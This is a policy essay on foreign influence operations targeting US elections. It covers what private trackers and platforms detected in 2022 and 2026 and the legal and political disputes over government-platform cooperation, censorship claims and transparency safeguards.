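An influence operation has an effect only if real people see it and then think or do something they otherwise wouldn't have. Trackers can estimate whether people saw it. If hardly anyone did, the operation almost certainly changed very little. A large audience is much weaker evidence of success, and, as DiResta points out, some of the likes and shares may come from the operation's own accounts. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, and they can't do that with only a list of suspended accounts.

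Twitter's data from the 2022 midterms is an example of a large effort with a small audience. On October 26, 2022, the company gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks that had targeted the elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis six days later, a week before the vote. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them, or 84 percent, had received no likes.

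People can read a tweet without liking it, so the networks' audience was larger than the likes suggest. Engagement also varied around the average. One of the Iranian networks attracted some attention, and the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. The data don't show whether that tweet changed anyone's vote. Still, the researchers could see that real Americans vastly outnumbered the fake accounts in the conversations those accounts were trying to join.

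### What trackers found before the 2026 midterms

The Russian group Storm-1516 had a much larger audience in October 2026. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced the spread of one of its false claims. On October 20, an X account created the month before posted two fraudulent videos making a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Fifteen accounts that Linvill flagged as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. That video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea.

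Clemson and several other research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516. Graphika thought AI had probably generated them, while Linvill said Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. By late on October 21, X had suspended the account that first posted the videos and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had removed their posts. Private trackers and a platform detected the operation, attributed it, warned the public and disrupted it in only three days, but the video had already spread widely.

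They could not establish whether Russia had paid for that spread. Linvill says that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers who know how to talk to their own followers, and one of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X. That is grounds for suspicion, but a university researcher, unlike a prosecutor, can't demand the account holder's bank records.

The effect of the 857,000 views is just as uncertain. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, arguing that such videos mostly reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, thinks posts in the last weeks of a campaign are meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect turnout. If she is right, even a survey of voters' opinions could miss the effect.

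The trackers had first seen these methods abroad. The same Russian operations had targeted elections in France and Germany earlier in the year, and Clemson had published a report on Storm-1516 in Hungary's parliamentary election. The trackers' findings in the United States also matched the classified assessment that members of Congress described that week.

Chinese activity was more scattered, and less of it concerned particular candidates. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) examined accounts on X that posed as Americans, Australians and Filipinos and posted AI-written comments on each country's politics. It judged a Chinese origin "very likely", based on how the accounts coordinated their messages and how the text was put together. Later in February, FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) described more than 330 fake accounts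 likely connected to China. Among other claims, the accounts blamed Trump for the worsening fentanyl crisis.

In August the think tank found a smaller network of at least 50 accounts and other outlets across ten platforms. According to FDD's *China-Linked Social Media Network Seeks To Shift COVID Responsibility From China* (2026), the network was spreading the claim that bioweapons developed in American laboratories caused the pandemic. That fits Linvill's view that China generally cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of each other, though the fentanyl posts fit it less well.

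The Media Forensics Hub published a report about a multilingual operation on X, Instagram and Bluesky. It linked the operation to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which was behind the phishing emails Microsoft reported in 2024.

Other trackers looked at changes over time. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* used machine learning to identify pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X and compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found the operators using AI to illustrate posts and translate them for new audiences. The company sends the full report only on request. Six weeks before the vote, Tisler's *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (2026) pointed to threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors for "a glimpse" of how foreign tactics were changing.

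These findings all predate the vote. Researchers tracking Storm-1516 expected it to spread false claims about voting and ballot processing in the days around the election, when federal agencies had issued their joint warning two years earlier.

### Private capacity shrank too

Researchers could analyze the 2022 networks because Twitter gave them its data and left them free to contradict the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the data. For a short time the arrangement seemed likely to survive, and Musk reposted a message promoting the Stanford analysis. Within months, congressional investigators and the "Twitter Files", a series of articles based on the company's internal documents, were describing contacts between platforms, researchers and government agencies as a censorship scheme.

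The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Contractors linked to the Pentagon ran some of those operations. The observatory was one of the few organizations that regularly checked platforms' claims against its own evidence, and it sometimes disagreed with them. DiResta says political pressure shut the observatory down. Federal money for related research also shrank. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American universities, began canceling grants for studies of misinformation.

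By early 2024, X had also largely left the arrangements through which companies shared information about influence networks, according to a Washington Post report that DiResta cites. Likely as a result, the Stanford team found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already identified. Of these, 81 were linked to China.

X still removes fake accounts, as its suspensions in October 2026 show, but outsiders now have much less data to check its claims against. Researchers had every tweet to work with in 2022, while in 2026 Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot. Even that was possible only because Clemson had kept its own data on accounts X had suspended.

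## Whether companies should have this role

X, OpenAI and Microsoft now do much of the public reporting on influence operations, but no US law requires them to, and each decides what to investigate and release. Some people want companies to do more. Others think companies can help but can't replace a government, and some Republicans see the tracking as part of a system that suppresses Americans' speech. The Trump administration's stated policy is to expose and rebut foreign propaganda without blocking it.

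### Doing more, or only helping

The Brennan Center wants technology companies to "double down" on detection and to publish regular reports on how large each campaign was and what they did about it. It also wants the government to rebuild its own capacity and alert platforms to what it finds, so that companies do not carry the work alone. Its advice to companies is hard to fault for the months before an election, because they already hold the data. The weakness is that companies must be willing to act, which the Brennan Center concedes when it says they can limit the damage "should they choose".

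Some companies may choose not to take on this role. Tom Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (2026) that closing the State Department's office left detection to private companies, at least some of which "don't care". His example is X, which once tried to catch coordinated fake accounts wherever they appeared but, he says, now acts when they reach Community Notes, the corrections that users write and rate. Uren wrote that in April, and X's announcement about Chinese accounts in August shows that it sometimes looks beyond Community Notes.

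The government can't do without companies either. Deric Palmer, who ran a program protecting senior military officials from online impersonators, had a team of three. In one year they dealt with 242,000 fake accounts, often with contractors' software. "I don't think just one government entity can do it," Palmer said in Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war*.

That is a good argument for companies as helpers, but it doesn't give them a public mandate. Congress can question an agency's director in a hearing or cut off the agency's funding, as it did with the GEC. Microsoft doesn't owe the public an explanation if MTAC publishes fewer reports, as it appears to have done after 2024.

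### Commercial and political interests

Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits commercially when customers worry about state hackers. In February 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replaced the company's head of security with an executive whom he praised for building big businesses and bringing products to market. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, took this as a sign that Microsoft now prioritizes selling security products over making its own products secure. A staff announcement is weak evidence for that claim, which concerns Microsoft's software rather than MTAC. No evidence has turned up that MTAC inflated a threat to help sales. In August 2024 it volunteered that Iran's fake news sites had attracted no significant promotion on social media, which made the threat look less serious.

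The incentive is more direct for investors and small firms. Dave DeWalt runs NightDragon, a venture capital firm that invests in companies tracking influence efforts. He told Nextgov/FCW that businesses face a "brand breach problem" and that "we're just seeing the beginning of this". He may be right, but he stands to gain if businesses believe him. Other private firms run influence operations themselves. Black Iceberg Holdings learned that North Korean soldiers in Russia were subscribing to adult content creators, and asked the creators to do things like open a refrigerator on camera so the soldiers would see ordinary life abroad.

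Microsoft also sells to the federal government, which can worry people with opposite politics. A company that wants contracts might be too receptive to an official's tip about somebody's posts. Under another president, it might keep quiet about an operation that helps the president's party. MTAC's public output fell at about the time the administration changed, but no public evidence connects the fall to contracts, so for now this bias is only a possibility.

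AI companies need data centers, which the Chinese network attacked in its posts, so OpenAI would benefit if opposition to data centers looked foreign. So would Elon Musk, who owns X and also has an AI company. DiResta makes this point about both companies, but she also notes that OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the network's own accounts. X gave no similar assurance. OpenAI's finding went against its own interest, which makes its report more believable.

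### The charges against Microsoft

Mike Benz, who worked briefly at the State Department at the end of Trump's first term, launched the Foundation for Freedom Online in April 2022. Type Investigations' *How Ideas of a Vast Censorship Network Moved From the Online Fringe* (2026) describes him as the most prolific promoter of the idea of a "censorship-industrial complex", in which agencies, researchers and technology companies work together to silence conservatives. Two of the article's writers had collaborated with Bellingcat, an investigative group the Foundation has criticized, so they are not entirely disinterested. But Benz is clearly influential. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave him an interview about closing R/FIMI and said, "We ended government-sponsored censorship in the United States". Republicans in Congress had reached similar conclusions. After a 14-month investigation, the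 House Small Business Committee (2024) found that the federal government "has fueled a censorship ecosystem" and funded groups that try to cut off news outlets' revenue because of their lawful speech.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *How Microsoft Helped Build The Censorship Industry* applies the theory to Microsoft. Much of its evidence is real, including emails, résumés and White House visitor logs, but it often proves less than the Foundation concludes.

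The most serious charge against MTAC concerns Clint Watts. Before joining Microsoft, Watts created Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that was supposed to identify Russian influence operations on Twitter. Twitter employees complained in internal emails that few of the accounts it tracked looked clearly Russian or clearly automated. Yoel Roth, who ran the company's trust and safety team, wrote that the dashboard labeled real people "Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". The emails are a good reason to ask MTAC to show more of its evidence. They are weaker proof of censorship, because they show that Twitter employees distrusted the dashboard, and the Foundation offers nothing to show that MTAC uses the same method.

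The Foundation also describes a scheme in Alabama's 2017 Senate race in which operators posed as conservative voters and planted the idea that Russian bots were supporting the Republican, Roy Moore. It says Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board, funded them, but it cites no Microsoft funding. Its description is also inconsistent, first equating the scheme with accounts that Hamilton 68 had identified and later calling it "another" effort.

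Microsoft did pay for research. The Foundation counts at least $1.76 million since 2018 for Jacob Shapiro's work at Princeton and at least $960,000 since 2015 for Jevin West at the University of Washington. West's colleague Kate Starbird received $250,000 in 2022 to study election disinformation. Paying for a study doesn't suppress anyone's speech, though it makes these researchers less convincing as independent judges of Microsoft. The Foundation objects that a study by Shapiro treated content as deceptive because of its origin, even if it was true. But under that definition, researchers don't have to decide what is true. A Russian agent posing as a Texan deceives readers about who is talking to them, even if the content is accurate.

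The Foundation asserts that the Election Integrity Partnership, the project at the center of the dispute over the 2020 tips, began "at the behest of the federal government". The passage it reproduces as proof describes consultation rather than orders. Students took the idea to the Stanford Internet Observatory, which assembled partners "in consultation with CISA and other stakeholders". But the passage also gives critics some support. According to it, no agency had an explicit mandate to correct election falsehoods, and the First Amendment would probably rule out law enforcement action against domestic ones. CISA knew that the partnership was there partly to do what the government couldn't.

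The partnership's work was limited. *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that platforms took no detectable action on 65 percent of the links it reported, labeled 21 percent and removed 13 percent. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz* explains that the partnership tracked 22 million tweets, which critics have often claimed it censored, and identified 2,890 as breaking Twitter's rules. DiResta and Jankowicz have both been accused of censorship themselves. In 2022 a Microsoft employee, Matthew Masterson, asked Starbird to tell colleagues about the project's "partnership with Microsoft". This shows a connection, but the Foundation does not establish what Microsoft's role was.

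Its weakest section is about the Disinformation Governance Board, a Homeland Security body that the Biden administration announced in April 2022 and soon abandoned. Its evidence of "Microsoft's role" is that Tim Maurer was involved in setting up the board while he was a government official. Microsoft hired Maurer in December 2023, long after the board was abandoned. The Foundation also calls Masterson the board's architect, based on an article he co-wrote before joining Microsoft and a White House meeting whose subject it admits it doesn't know. After joining the company, Masterson did text CISA's director that "Platforms have got to get comfortable with gov't", which shows that he wanted closer cooperation and wasn't getting it.

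None of the documents the Foundation quotes shows Microsoft asking a platform to remove an American's post. The case against the company's advertising business is better documented. Xandr, which Microsoft owned, followed a secret blacklist of conservative websites from a British group called the Global Disinformation Index. After the Washington Examiner's *Disinformation Inc* series exposed this, Microsoft suspended its subscription and opened an internal review. Xandr then deleted labels such as "false/misleading" from right-leaning sites, the Washington Examiner found. By following the blacklist, Xandr acted on political judgments about American publishers that could cost them money. Even Just Security's *Is the U.S. Abandoning the Fight Against Foreign Information Operations?*, which defends the closed federal offices, acknowledges "sloppy conflation" of disinformation with right-wing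 media. But MTAC did not handle ad placement, and nothing connects its analysts to the blacklist.

The Foundation quotes no reply from Microsoft. The closest thing to one is an earlier statement by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Won't Label Fake News as False* (2022). He said he didn't think people "want governments to tell them what's true or false", or want technology companies to do so. Neowin's *Microsoft hints that labeling fake news as false could be misinterpreted* reported that Microsoft might instead expose the people behind propaganda. MTAC's reports mostly take that approach, but Xandr's labels did not, as WORLD's *Ministries of Truth?* pointed out.

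### Informing a platform and coercing it

Officials may criticize a post or give a platform information about it, but they may not threaten the platform to make it take down protected speech. The Supreme Court restated that limit in NRA v. Vullo (2024), which concerned a New York regulator's pressure on insurers. The Court could have applied the limit to social media the same year in Murthy v. Missouri, but it decided that case on other grounds.

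Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued in 2022, alleging that the Biden administration pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty barred much of the government from talking to platforms about such content. An appeals court narrowed the order, finding that the White House and the FBI had gone too far but that the State Department had only educated platforms about foreign actors' "tools and techniques", as Just Security recounts. The Supreme Court then ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts and were likely to cause more. The majority did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Three justices dissented, and the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes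 them calling the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

The case changed the government's behavior anyway. Nextgov/FCW reports that the FBI and CISA had largely stopped coordinating takedowns with platforms by around mid-2023, well before the cuts.

In March 2026 the Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. For ten years, CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may not threaten platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a platform's decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026) reproduces the exceptions, which still let the agencies share information that companies "are free to use as they wish" and let officials call a post wrong. The ban protects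 only the plaintiffs' own content on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and Microsoft's LinkedIn.

Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech", but an agreement between parties is not a court's finding, and by then both parties wanted the same result. The Brownstone Institute's *A Free Speech Victory, Sort of*, from the free-speech side, called the government's concessions "decorative". It has a point, because the settlement would still let CISA tell X that it thinks an account is Russian. This is awkward for the administration, which had accused the closed offices of censorship but agreed to a settlement that allows the ordinary warnings several of them gave.

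In a separate case, the conservative group America First Legal represented two of the same plaintiffs, Jill Hines and Jim Hoft, in a suit against the private researchers who ran the Election Integrity Partnership. Doughty dismissed the suit for lack of standing on July 1, 2026. He agreed that discovery had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the project coerced platforms to censor the plaintiffs. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, reports that Hines's content appeared in a single file, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. DiResta was a defendant, but the ruling is hard to dismiss as friendly because Doughty had sided against the government in 2023. The researchers still suffered for their win, since Stanford spent millions of dollars and DiResta lost her job.

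The law does not fully protect a company like Microsoft from government pressure. Tracking foreign accounts and publishing the results is Microsoft's own speech, and a threat to cancel its contracts over a LinkedIn post would be coercion. But an official may not need to threaten a company that hopes to win the next contract, and it would be hard to prove in court that this hope had changed the company's behavior.

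### Exposure and counterspeech

Sarah Rogers suggests getting around the problem by leaving the propaganda up and telling people where it came from. *Written Testimony of Sarah B. Rogers* (2026) lists foreign propaganda among the "real policy challenges that prompt misguided, censorious responses". In May she rejected any "centralized thumb on the scale", especially a government one, according to Jewish Insider's *Public diplomacy head Sarah Rogers touts Trump admin's balance of free speech* (2026). She said her department was using AI to trace foreign propaganda and that people needed tools to judge for themselves what was authentic.

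In a leaked cable, Rubio had already told embassies to "take an assertive stance" against anti-American propaganda and covert operations (FDD, *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare*, 2026). The cable recommended Community Notes, but Uren objects that these check facts rather than identify campaigns. They also tend to fail on divisive subjects, because a note appears only when enough users agree, and an operation can use its own accounts to fake disagreement. The cable also told embassies to recruit local influencers to carry their messages. If those influencers hide who is behind the messages, the United States will be running its own influence operations.

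A strong argument for exposing influence operations is that it leaves readers free to decide for themselves. But somebody has to find the operations first, and the State Department had dismissed many of the people who found them. When X announced the Chinese network, Rogers welcomed "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that exposing such networks was exactly what Stanford and the old Twitter used to do.

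An official who exposes propaganda can also pass judgment on fellow citizens. In May, Rogers gave the example of an outdated map of American bases that spread during the Iran war, and said "Western leftists" had been "eagerly retweeting" it for an adversary. She has every right to say so, and the consent decree protects such statements, but people on the left might well feel that the government is taking sides against them.

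Rebutting a false story can also spread it. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson describe following 11 false Storm-1516 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and yachts together before, so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting the posts on X that did. In the week after a story appeared, posts about it made up an average of about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy. The researchers think Russia wanted to change what people talked about more than what they believed. If so, a post debunking the yacht story may serve Russia too, and a keyword count would include it. A company that publicizes an operation nobody has noticed also risks spreading its stories.

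### Safeguards

DiResta wants platforms to resume giving outside researchers the data behind their takedowns. Researchers could then check how large a network was, whether anyone paid attention to it and whether it wrongly included ordinary Americans, as Hamilton 68 did. They still couldn't confirm who ran it without login records. Releasing posts also costs money and can expose people whom a platform has accused by mistake. The Clemson team used a cheaper method, which relied mostly on counts of posts containing certain words and used a sample of full posts to check them. Platforms could offer such counts without sharing everyone's messages. Microsoft could publish more of the web addresses and archived pages behind MTAC's findings, but not a victim's email.

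With even less effort, MTAC could say how sure it is that a state directs an operation, using terms it has defined, and what kind of evidence it has. Headlines would be less dramatic, but readers would know whether an attribution rests on a login record or on a resemblance to earlier videos. Stating confidence doesn't correct a bad method, though, so this works best alongside outside checks.

Fixed rules for notifying targets would limit a company's freedom to choose whom to warn and when. During Trump's first term, the intelligence agencies published criteria for notifying people about foreign interference, which Just Security counts among the government's useful steps. A company could adopt its own criteria and apply them equally to both parties, so that an executive with a contract pending could not quietly delay a warning. However, a notification deadline may force the company to speak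 before it is sure, or alert the operators while investigators are still watching them. Exceptions for those cases would restore some of the company's discretion.

Companies could drop any of these promises when they became inconvenient. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some transparency from large platforms, enforced by heavy fines. Congress could pass a similar law, though that is unlikely, according to Just Security. An American regulator that could fine platforms over their disclosures would have a new way to pressure them about speech.
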